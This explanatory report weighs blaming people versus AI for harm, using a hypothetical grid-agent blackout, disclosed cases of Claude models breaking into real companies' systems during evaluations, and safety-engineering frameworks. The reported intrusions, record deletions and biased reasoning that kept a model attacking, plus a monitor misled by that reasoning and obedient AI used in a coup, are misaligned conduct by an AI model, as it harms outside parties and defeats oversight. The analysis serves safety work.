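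Company executives can also be blamed. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to users. It alleges that he chose which features to release, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on by default. OpenAI's defence and Florida's complaint both attribute harm to human decisions, but blaming Raine supports better enforcement of the terms of use, while blaming Altman supports changes to the product.

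### When it makes sense to blame people

The best argument for blaming people is that they respond to penalties. Drunk drivers accounted for nearly half of US road deaths in 1982 and less than a third by 2012, after states toughened their laws, police stepped up enforcement and public attitudes changed. Safer cars alone would not explain why the drunk drivers' share fell.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20,000 by having an AI agent run a scam, and considers the punishment as bad as losing $100,000. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $10,000, so the scam is worth trying. If identity checks and good logs raise that chance to 30 percent, the expected penalty is $30,000 and the scam is no longer worth trying. These safeguards can therefore prevent crimes even when they don't block any requests.

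Excusing people would also invite abuse. If courts accepted "the agent chose the method" as an excuse, people could commit fraud with less legal risk by giving an agent vague instructions. The delegation experiments that Leib and colleagues summarise suggest that some people would do this.

Deterrence has less effect on foreign spies whom the police can't reach and on attackers who expect to die. Threatening to punish honest mistakes can also backfire, because staff may hide the near misses that would reveal a bad design. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, since the 1970s to address this problem. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. An electricity company could adopt a similar rule for its AI agents, disciplining engineers who secretly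 switch off an approval prompt and protecting those who report doing so by mistake.

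## What the machine label prescribes and what it leaves out

If the inquiry into the blackout named the agent as the main cause, attention would move from the engineer to the company that built it. The developer would have to find out why its agent deletes things it should repair. It might also have to keep the agent away from power grids until it had fixed the problem. Its main options would be these:

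| Measure | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to training | The developer rewards better behaviour and removes exercises that reward cheating | Nobody may know which part of the training caused the fault |
| Behavioural testing | Testers stage risky situations and record what the model does | Testers can stage only the situations they think of |
| Interpretability | Researchers study the model's internal activity for signs of what it is representing | The evidence is often weak |
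| Isolation | Test systems have no connection to the outside world | One wrong setting can create a connection |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the model's actions and stop dangerous ones | Watchers can miss harm or notice it too late |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes the model out of service | Customers lose a useful system, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Limits on autonomy | The system has few permissions and needs approval for irreversible steps | Work slows down, and people may approve steps without reading them |

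Isolating the model and limiting its autonomy can help even if the inquiry has blamed the wrong party, but retraining it helps only if its behaviour contributed to the harm.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In 2026 Anthropic changed its mind about how far to blame its own models for a series of break-ins. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. At the time, the company thought the break-ins were closer to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

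The same outside partner built all four tests. In each, Claude's task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released versions, which is normal in such tests.

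| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
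| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, and later realised that it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context.

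Anthropic calls the first fault "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The reruns are good evidence for both because they show which facts changed the model's actions. The evidence about what Mythos 5 "really" believed is not as good, because the interpretability results were only weakly suggestive and the model answered follow-up questions inconsistently.

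A company has little commercial reason to call its own product misaligned, which makes the September finding more believable. But Anthropic also uses the incidents to argue for a policy it favours, coordinated limits on the pace of AI development. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate investigation.

The remedies for the configuration error are ordinary engineering and management. Someone should check the isolation before each run, the instructions should name the permitted targets, and outside partners should have to meet fixed standards. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Clearer instructions might have stopped Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in reruns that included clues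 that the attack was unauthorised.

The finding of misalignment calls for changes to the models. Anthropic has added tests for these faults, including a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour, but 30 percent is far too high to do without isolation.

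Isolation looks like the better remedy only when a model doesn't have to work on the real internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. There was no configuration error to correct, so prevention would have required a better-behaved model, closer monitoring or tighter limits on what it could do. The same measures would be needed for the many customers who connect agents to the internet because the work requires it.

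Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A fault in a model can therefore weaken the measures meant to contain it.

### Why a flaw in a model spreads

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so they all share the same flaws. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs, all of which attacked the same company. Punishing one user does not change how the model behaves with the next user.

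Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a day, and in one task in a million it deletes something important. That is ten incidents a day, mostly affecting people who did nothing unusual. Banning or retraining those ten people would barely change the next day's total. If a new version of the agent cut the rate by the same proportion as the fall from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's simulation, it would prevent about six of the ten. This is the best reason to treat a model's behaviour as the main cause, even when a careful user could have prevented a particular incident.

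But human mistakes can also spread widely. The same partner's faulty set-up exposed four different Claude models to the internet. An unsafe default setting or an outdated database can affect everyone who relies on it. Investigators should therefore look for what the incidents have in common. In Anthropic's case, that included both the partner's set-up and the models' tendency to ignore inconvenient evidence.

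Repairing a model is also harder than closing a network connection. Anthropic examined its training and could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. The newer models show it less often, which is encouraging, but without a known cause Anthropic can't be sure that it has removed the flaw rather than made it rarer in the situations it tests.

### Managers, deadlines and competitors

An inquiry limited to the model's reasoning will not examine why the break-ins went unnoticed for so long. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident because it left out some runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

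These facts raise questions for managers that retraining Claude does not answer: who was supposed to watch the tests, whether they had enough time and staff, and who decided to rely on an outside partner's assurance that the tests were offline. Haste also affected the July diagnosis, since Anthropic says that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly limited its first analysis. California's AB 316 stops a company from using its model's autonomy as a defence in court, but it does not require investigators to examine the company's staffing.

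A developer that delays a release by three months to retrain a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases on time. Grey and Segerie list competitive races and corporate indifference among the factors that worsen every type of AI risk. A finding of misalignment can hide both factors, because it makes the problem look like one for scientists when an executive may have known about the behaviour and released the model anyway.

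Ajeya Cotra of METR supports part of the case for blaming machines. After studying the attack on Hugging Face, she told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much better at finding holes in six months. But she also wants minimum standards for every laboratory, which would keep careful developers from losing business to careless ones. Researchers can improve agents' motivations, but only governments, or the companies acting together, can set those standards.

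The machine label also leaves out malicious users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A model can help such users by understanding a request and carrying it out well, as a good assistant should, so making Claude less reckless would not address their harmful intent.

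### Why obedience can increase the risk of misuse

If retraining worked perfectly and every AI system did what its operator wanted, the agent in the blackout would have repaired the fault. A terrorist's agent would have worked just as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument has four steps:

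1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity, either for its own purposes or for someone else's.
2. People cannot carry out a long plan with a system that does not share their goals, whether the plan is good or bad.
3. Alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and useful to the people who direct them.
4. Some of those people will have terrible aims, so the techniques can make catastrophic misuse more likely while making a takeover by the AI itself less likely.

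Some philosophers think this follows from the meaning of "aligned". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because an AI system could in principle be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody for it to disregard. Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques that developers actually use. They are worried about these:

- **Learning from feedback.** People or another AI system rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, including to someone asking about a weapon. Developers also train it to refuse such requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals.
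- **Representation engineering.** Researchers identify internal patterns associated with a trait such as honesty and insert them to strengthen it. The same method can make a model less honest.
- **Corrigibility.** The system lets people correct its goals. Anyone who gains control of it can then "correct" it to serve their own.

They also distinguish between two kinds of alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals now, while a dynamically aligned one keeps sharing them as they change. Suppose a general commissions an AI system to defend a country and later decides to rule it. A dynamically aligned system would help with the coup. A statically aligned one would keep defending the country, but it would also keep pursuing any goal its makers had got wrong.

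Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several ways to reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, which should make the model harder to trick. Control methods are meant to prevent harm even if the system's goals are bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have most confidence in governance, such as independent risk assessments before release, checks on customers' identities and less competitive pressure, because these measures rarely reduce one risk by increasing the other.

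Training on feedback can also reduce misuse, because developers use it to teach models to refuse criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to this objection that a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous. They are probably right, but no company would sell such a model. Customers pay for obedience, so developers will train for it whether or not a regulator asks. So a regulator needs to know what the next safety requirement would add to that training.

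Some requirements would probably reduce both risks. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A model that looked for such clues itself would be less likely to hit the wrong company by mistake, and somewhat harder for a criminal to use. The protection would be limited, since the spies of 2025 told Claude that their work was legitimate.

Those spies also raise a difficulty for the second step of the argument. They misused a model even though they had to check its work, so misuse doesn't require a reliable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment may be enough for a catastrophe, and the case supports their wider point, since a more reliable model would have been more useful to the spies.

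Even if the trade-off is real, whether an alignment technique is worth using depends on the size of the trade-off. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 4 to 1 percent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1 to 2 percent. The total risk falls from about 5 to about 3 percent, so the technique is worth using. If misuse rose to 5 percent instead, the total would be about 6 percent and the technique would do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and do not recommend giving up on alignment. Their argument is most useful against a regulator who would certify a system as safe just because it follows instructions.

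### Using obedient AI to seize power

Seizing control of a country normally requires soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle if they obeyed a small group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such a group could use AGI to take control covertly, or to manipulate the public into accepting its members as leaders.

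A developer's staff and governments are better placed than ordinary customers to use a model in a coup, because staff can change the model's goals directly and a government could force them to do so. Most of the measures that follow from blaming machines would fail against these people. The model would pass a test of whether it follows its operators' instructions, and an approval prompt would not help if the person approving each step was leading the coup.

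Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want safety evaluations to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal a model, as well as by users. They also want companies to document how they balance their own interests against those of users and the public. A developer could go further by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's goals and by letting outsiders inspect the record. Publishing the weights of powerful models might prevent one group from monopolising them, but it would also give every malicious user access, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure which effect would be larger.

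Grey and Segerie classify the concentration of power as a systemic risk, separate from both misuse and misalignment. That classification may fit a gradual process in which a few companies come to dominate an economy. But a deliberate coup is misuse by any ordinary definition, and an investigator who looks only for machines that disobeyed will miss it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the Defense Secretary cited a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster.

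Many people immediately suspected AI. Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the US military had reportedly used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the Pentagon was quarrelling publicly with Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to ask the Defense Secretary about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. But Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile lists of targets years in advance.

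The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that satellite images showed a single site in 2013, while images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. A decade later, the targeting data still did not reflect this change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old information showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

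Just Security reports that investigators were considering whether human analysts, an AI-assisted mapping system or both contributed to the strike on the Minab school, although officials thought a role for AI unlikely. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats human error as the key factor. But more than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

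If the military had acted on the first suspicion, it might have retrained Claude or removed it from targeting. Either way, the outdated entry would have stayed in the database for the next person or program to use. Removing AI could also have made such errors harder to catch. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can examine far more information than human reviewers and even a simple internet search would have revealed the school. The argument holds only if someone asks the system to check. Software that ranked targets from the same database would have repeated the mistake.

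Blaming individual analysts would also leave a lot out. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Faster software may add to the time pressure on analysts. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting program, can cut planning from hours or days to minutes. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

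A better rule would make every target entry expire unless someone had recently checked it against new images and public records. That rule could have protected the school whether an analyst or a program had selected the target.

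## Choosing measures when both people and machines contributed

A military that makes old target entries expire does not first have to decide whether analysts or software were to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. This is an advantage, because an inquiry into the main cause may take years, and the system involved often keeps running in the meantime, as the 737 MAX did. An analyst can choose measures before the inquiry ends, in five steps:

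1. List every link in the causal chain that was necessary for the harm, including the doubtful ones.
2. Name everyone who could break each link.
3. Write down at least one measure for each of them.
4. Estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, what it would cost and what side effects it would have.
5. Choose the combination that reduces the risk most for the money available, and set a date for checking the estimates.

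One cause of the blackout was the missing approval prompt. To prevent a repeat, the developer could make the prompt compulsory for deletions, and the electricity company could require a second person's consent before anyone switches it off. Both measures would slow down urgent repairs. Another cause was the agent's choice to delete the control environment, which the developer could address by retraining the agent. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right about current alignment techniques, retraining might also make the agent more useful to criminals.

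The fourth step is the hardest because lists of safeguards are easier to find than evidence that the safeguards work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes a map of safeguards and instructs AI assistants that use it to distinguish clearly between the listing of a safeguard and evidence that it works.

### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), describes a tool for listing measures. Haddon, a doctor who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, divided an accident into the time before, during and after the damaging event. He then considered the person, the machine and the surroundings in each phase. For an industrial machine, his measures include a shield over the moving parts, an automatic shutoff if a worker gets caught, and an emergency release for a trapped hand. A matrix for the blackout might look like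 this:

| | Person | AI agent | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Engineers learn which requests are dangerous | The agent has no permission to delete | Managers allow time for approvals |
| During the deletion | A second engineer can stop the agent | The agent stops if a check fails | The software delays large deletions by ten minutes |
| Afterwards | Staff practise running the grid by hand | The agent leaves the rebuild to people | The company has a tested backup, and hospitals have generators |

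An inquiry that blamed the engineer would probably fill in the first column, and one that blamed the agent would probably fill in the second. Both might miss the generators, which would have saved lives whoever caused the blackout. The matrix also works for deliberate harm. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies it to terrorist bombings of subways.

Haddon also listed ten general strategies, the first of which is to avoid creating the hazard. For the blackout, that would mean keeping autonomous agents off the grid's control software. Blaming people or machines doesn't naturally lead to this option, because it directs attention to improving the users or the models. Krueger made a similar point to Steven Byrnes about a chart that seemed to assume a manual for building advanced AI safely. Krueger replied that people can decline to develop dangerous technologies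 if they coordinate well enough.

*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) gives the most important advice for mixed cases, which is not to choose measures by how much each factor contributed to the harm. Psychological problems may contribute to many car crashes, but screening drivers for them may still be a poor use of money. Airbags and guardrails save lives whether the driver was drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the brakes failed.

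Baker and Haddon also prefer "passive" protection, which works without anyone's cooperation, to "active" protection, which people have to remember to use. Their evidence comes from seat belts. Researchers showed professionally made television messages promoting belt use on only one of a town's two cable networks. The messages did not increase belt use, and a national campaign would have cost about $7 million. In 1974, carmakers introduced cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. In early results, about half of drivers wore belts in these cars, compared with a quarter in others. But drivers hated the device, and later that year Congress barred the government from requiring it.

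An approval prompt is an active measure because the engineer has to read it every time, while removing the agent's permission to delete is passive. But the history of the seat belt device suggests that the list of side effects should also include how much a measure annoys the people who could get rid of it.

### Barriers that fail together

In barrier analysis, an investigator identifies a hazard, what it could damage, and the barriers that should have separated them. The investigator then checks whether each barrier existed and worked, and if not, why. In the blackout, the approval prompt was off, nothing limited the agent's permission to delete, and there was no backup beyond its reach.

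The protection that barriers provide depends on why they fail as much as on how many there are. If three barriers each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if one manager's demand for speed leads staff to switch off the prompt, grant broad permissions and postpone testing the backup, all three might fail together nearly one time in ten.

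Extra barriers can also cause problems. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

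### Leveson's systems approach

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks investigators should treat accidents as failures of control. Legislators, regulators, managers and operators each set limits on the level below and need feedback about whether those limits are working. The investigator asks why these controls did not keep the system safe, and can find an answer even when nobody did anything wrong and no part failed.

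One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its designers told the programmers that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. The software had followed its instructions exactly, and a more reliable computer would have done the same, so the remedy was to change the instructions.

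Leveson's approach has a companion method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for finding hazards in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. The analyst first defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who controls what. The third step is to find unsafe control actions, such as an approval that comes too late, and the fourth is to work out how each could happen. For the blackout, the analyst would find in the third step that switching off the prompt removed the only point at which a person could refuse the deletion.

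Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used this and two related methods to study an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company. They built their picture of the company from laws and developers' published documents. Four important tasks had no named owner in those documents:

- keeping the rules on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter;
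- pausing or restricting an agent;
- reporting incidents.

They also found someone with the authority to expand an agent's use temporarily before an audit, but nobody with a matching authority to reduce it. Real companies may well have people who do these jobs. But if an analyst reaches the second step of the procedure and cannot name anyone who could break a link, they have found something to fix. Timing can be a problem too. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitor that takes 30 minutes to respond is fast enough, and it would clearly be too slow if an agent could delete a control environment in one minute.

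The method still depends on judgment. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. But the method makes analysts write down their assumptions, so a critic can see where to disagree.

Leveson's work also explains why the procedure ends with a date for checking the estimates. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. None of these decisions alone made the plant unsafe, but together they left it so that almost any slip could cause a disaster. A maintenance worker's omission then triggered the leak. An estimate of the plant's safety from before those changes would have been badly wrong by 1984, and an estimate of how well an agent's permissions work could become wrong in the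 same way.

### Calabresi's cheapest avoider

Someone has to pay for safety measures. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, even if that person or company is not the main cause or the one most at fault.

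Suppose 500 electricity companies use the same agent, and each could write its own limits on what the agent can delete for $20,000, or $10 million in total. If the developer could build one set of limits for everybody for $400,000, the developer should do it. But if safe limits depend on the details of each grid, and the developer would have to spend $50,000 to learn about each one, or $25 million in total, the electricity companies should write their own.

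The party that seems to be the cheapest avoider may not be the best choice. The engineer could have prevented the blackout at almost no expense by leaving the prompt on, but he would have had to do so on every hot afternoon, while a manager asked why the repair was taking so long. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead which party is in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The developer or the electricity company fits that description better than the engineer does.

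Calabresi's rule also works best when one party can prevent the harm alone. A mixed case may need measures from several parties, and if only one of them has to pay, the others have less reason to be careful. A legislature could compensate victims without waiting for a finding of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault funds as one of three approaches to harm from AI agents, alongside ordinary liability and immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. A fund would need to charge riskier companies more, or companies would gain little by becoming safer.

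### What each measure buys

In the invented example, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 5% when a malicious user has an autonomous agent. It is 0.2% without the user, 0.1% without the agent and 0.01% without either. Suppose that screening would remove 60% of malicious users, at a cost of 10 units. The risk would stay at 5% in the other 40% of cases, so the average would be

(0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 0.2%) = 2.12%.

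Permission limits that neutralise the agent in half of cases, at a cost of 4 units, would leave

(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 0.1%) = 2.55%.

If the two measures work independently, using both would leave

(0.4 × 0.5 × 5%) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2%) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.01%) ≈ 1.08%.

| Measure | Risk left | Reduction in points | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 2.12% | 2.88 | 10 | 0.29 |
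| Permission limits | 2.55% | 2.45 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Both | 1.08% | 3.92 | 14 | 0.28 |
| Screening, if attackers adapt | 4.04% | 0.96 | 10 | 0.10 |

Permission limits reduce risk more per unit of cost than screening does, although screening alone leaves less risk than the limits alone. If a regulator already has the limits, adding screening would cut the risk from 2.55% to 1.08%, or 0.15 percentage points per unit of cost. That is about half the reduction screening achieves alone, because the limits have already made many malicious users less dangerous.

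Whether adding screening to the limits is worth the cost depends on how large the loss would be. Suppose a unit of cost is $1 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 billion. Each percentage point of yearly risk then adds $10 million to the expected annual loss. Adding screening would reduce that loss by about $14.7 million and cost $10 million a year.

The last row of the table changes that answer. If attackers learn to use stolen identities and screening stops only 20% of them, screening alone leaves a risk of (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 0.2%) = 4.04%. Screening and permission limits together would leave about 2.06%, so adding screening to the limits would save only $4.9 million a year and cost $10 million. The regulator should buy the limits and skip the screening, unless someone can make it harder to evade.

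The assumption of independence also matters, because attackers skilled enough to get past screening may also be able to get around permission limits. In the worst case, where the limits fail against every attacker who passes the original screening, the two measures together leave about 2.03%, so adding the limits to screening would achieve almost nothing.

A measure that acts on neither the people nor the machines may do better than measures that act on either. Suppose the catastrophe is a blackout, and a tested backup costing 3 units would turn 60% of such blackouts into short outages. Combined with permission limits, the backup would leave a catastrophe risk of 0.4 × 2.55% = 1.02%. This is slightly less risk than limits and screening together would leave, for half the cost.

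These figures are invented, and an analyst will rarely have good ones. But the analyst can still do the calculation with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure for each measure. In this example, permission limits are good value whether or not attackers adapt to screening, so the regulator can adopt them before finding out which kind of attacker it faces.

### When attribution still matters

The difference between 2.12% and 4.04% comes entirely from how people respond to screening. If investigators find that a foreign spy agency was behind an incident, the analyst should use a figure closer to 20% than to 60%, because the agency has the time and money to find another way in. For opportunistic fraudsters, 60% may be reasonable. Attribution can therefore improve the estimates in the fourth step, though it doesn't determine which measure is best.

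The threat of prison can also deter people, but not an AI agent. Most serious crimes require proof of intent or at least recklessness, so investigators have to preserve evidence of what each person wanted and knew, even if that evidence doesn't affect the choice of technical measures.

Because every copy of a model shares its flaws, one repair can reach every customer. The developer can also look for flaws before release by running the same model thousands of times. If an agent does something disastrous in one of every 1,000 risky tasks, about 3,000 independent tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. An electricity company could not put one engineer through 3,000 emergencies. But the tests help only if they resemble real work and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does on the job.

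Developers can't run such tests on future criminals, so they ask specialists, called a red team, to act as the attackers. Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder than the red team does.

This contrast between people and machines has limits. Leveson points out that honest staff also adapt, bending procedures to get their work done. If engineers kept asking for exemptions until the permission limits worked in only 20% of cases, the risk would rise from 2.55% to 4.02%. An agent blocked from one route may also look for another. Analysts should expect the effect of any measure to change, and should watch for new tactics among attackers, shortcuts among staff, and new abilities in each version of a model.

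### Keeping the categories or recording the contributions

Google DeepMind's division of risks shows why categories can be useful. Shah and colleagues group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that affects what a safeguard has to withstand:

| Area | What drives the risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Test for dangerous abilities, then keep bad users from reaching them |
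| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Train it better, and treat it like an insider whom nobody trusts |
| Mistakes | The real world is complicated | Use ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | Create new norms or institutions |

Monitoring can help stop both misuse and misalignment, but for misuse it must detect a person trying to access a dangerous capability, while for misalignment it must detect harmful actions by a system that may be trying to hide them. A company that buys monitoring without deciding which kind it needs might get only one.

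The category of mistakes is especially relevant to the blackout. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Their remedies include software that checks each action before the agent carries it out, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. If the agent in the blackout didn't understand what the deletion would do, an inquiry that called it misaligned might recommend years of research when a simple check would have been enough.

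Some people would assign even mixed cases to a single category. Replying to Byrnes under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to use an AI system to become a dictator but fails to align it. He would count the result as an accident, because it doesn't matter what the person wanted if the system won't do it. This is sensible for predicting the outcome but less helpful for prevention, because stopping the would-be dictator would also have prevented the disaster.

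The case for recording contributions is that one event can support many explanations. In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali in Colombia. A pilot who wanted to head for a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, as the symbol on his chart suggested. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step:

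- the captain did not have the other pilot check the entry;
- he did not check how the change affected the flight path;
- the chart and the computer used different names for Rozo;
- the computer did not warn that "R" was not the nearest beacon;
- the airline had not trained its pilots about duplicate names;
- the company that supplied the charts and the data had not told airlines how they differed;
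- no international standard covered such databases.

Each one fully explains why the plane turned, and Leveson warns that choosing only one may reflect the person choosing more than the accident. Each also suggests a different measure. If the recorded cause were "pilot error", the airline would be led to the first two measures and perhaps the fifth, but the chart company could have prevented the same mistake at every airline that used its data.

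These two approaches can be used together. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and don't cover everything. A developer can use the categories to organise its specialists and its list of safeguards, while investigators record every necessary contribution to an incident.

A mixed case may need measures that don't follow from any single heading. Shah and colleagues leave safeguards for particular combinations of risks to future research, but in the invented example, 4.71 of the 5 percentage points of risk require both a malicious user and an autonomous agent. A developer might reduce that part of the risk by checking users' identity and purpose before letting an agent take its most dangerous actions for them. This rule would not affect most users or most of the agent's work.

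### Signs of a bad choice

If every measure in a plan acts on the same party, the analyst probably chose the measures based on who or what was blamed. According to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare, the search for a single root cause is seductive because it gives an illusion of control. Investigators usually settle on operator error or a technical fault and ignore management, and the same accident happens again. An analyst can quickly check a plan for this problem by placing its measures in a Haddon matrix and seeing whether they all fall in one column.

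A plan can also overlook AI use inside the company that built the system. Carlucci and colleagues chose this setting because agents there may be able to change the developer's code, its infrastructure and possibly the tests meant to catch bad behaviour. To check for this gap, an analyst can suppose that the same harm began with an employee's agent at the developer, then cross out every measure that would no longer apply, such as customer identity checks and account bans. If no measures remain, the plan needs more work.

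Finally, the analyst should find out who chose the label. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains over seven years in the late nineteenth century. Railway managers blamed the workers' errors. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, and the fatality rate fell. The managers may often have been right, since many of those workers probably had made a mistake, but their explanation also spared the railways the cost of new couplers. A convenient label doesn't always lead to a bad plan, as Amazon blamed user error for the Kiro outage and still introduced peer review. But when a label is convenient for the company, the analyst should work out what the company would have had to pay for under the other label and add those measures to the list.

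## A worked case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

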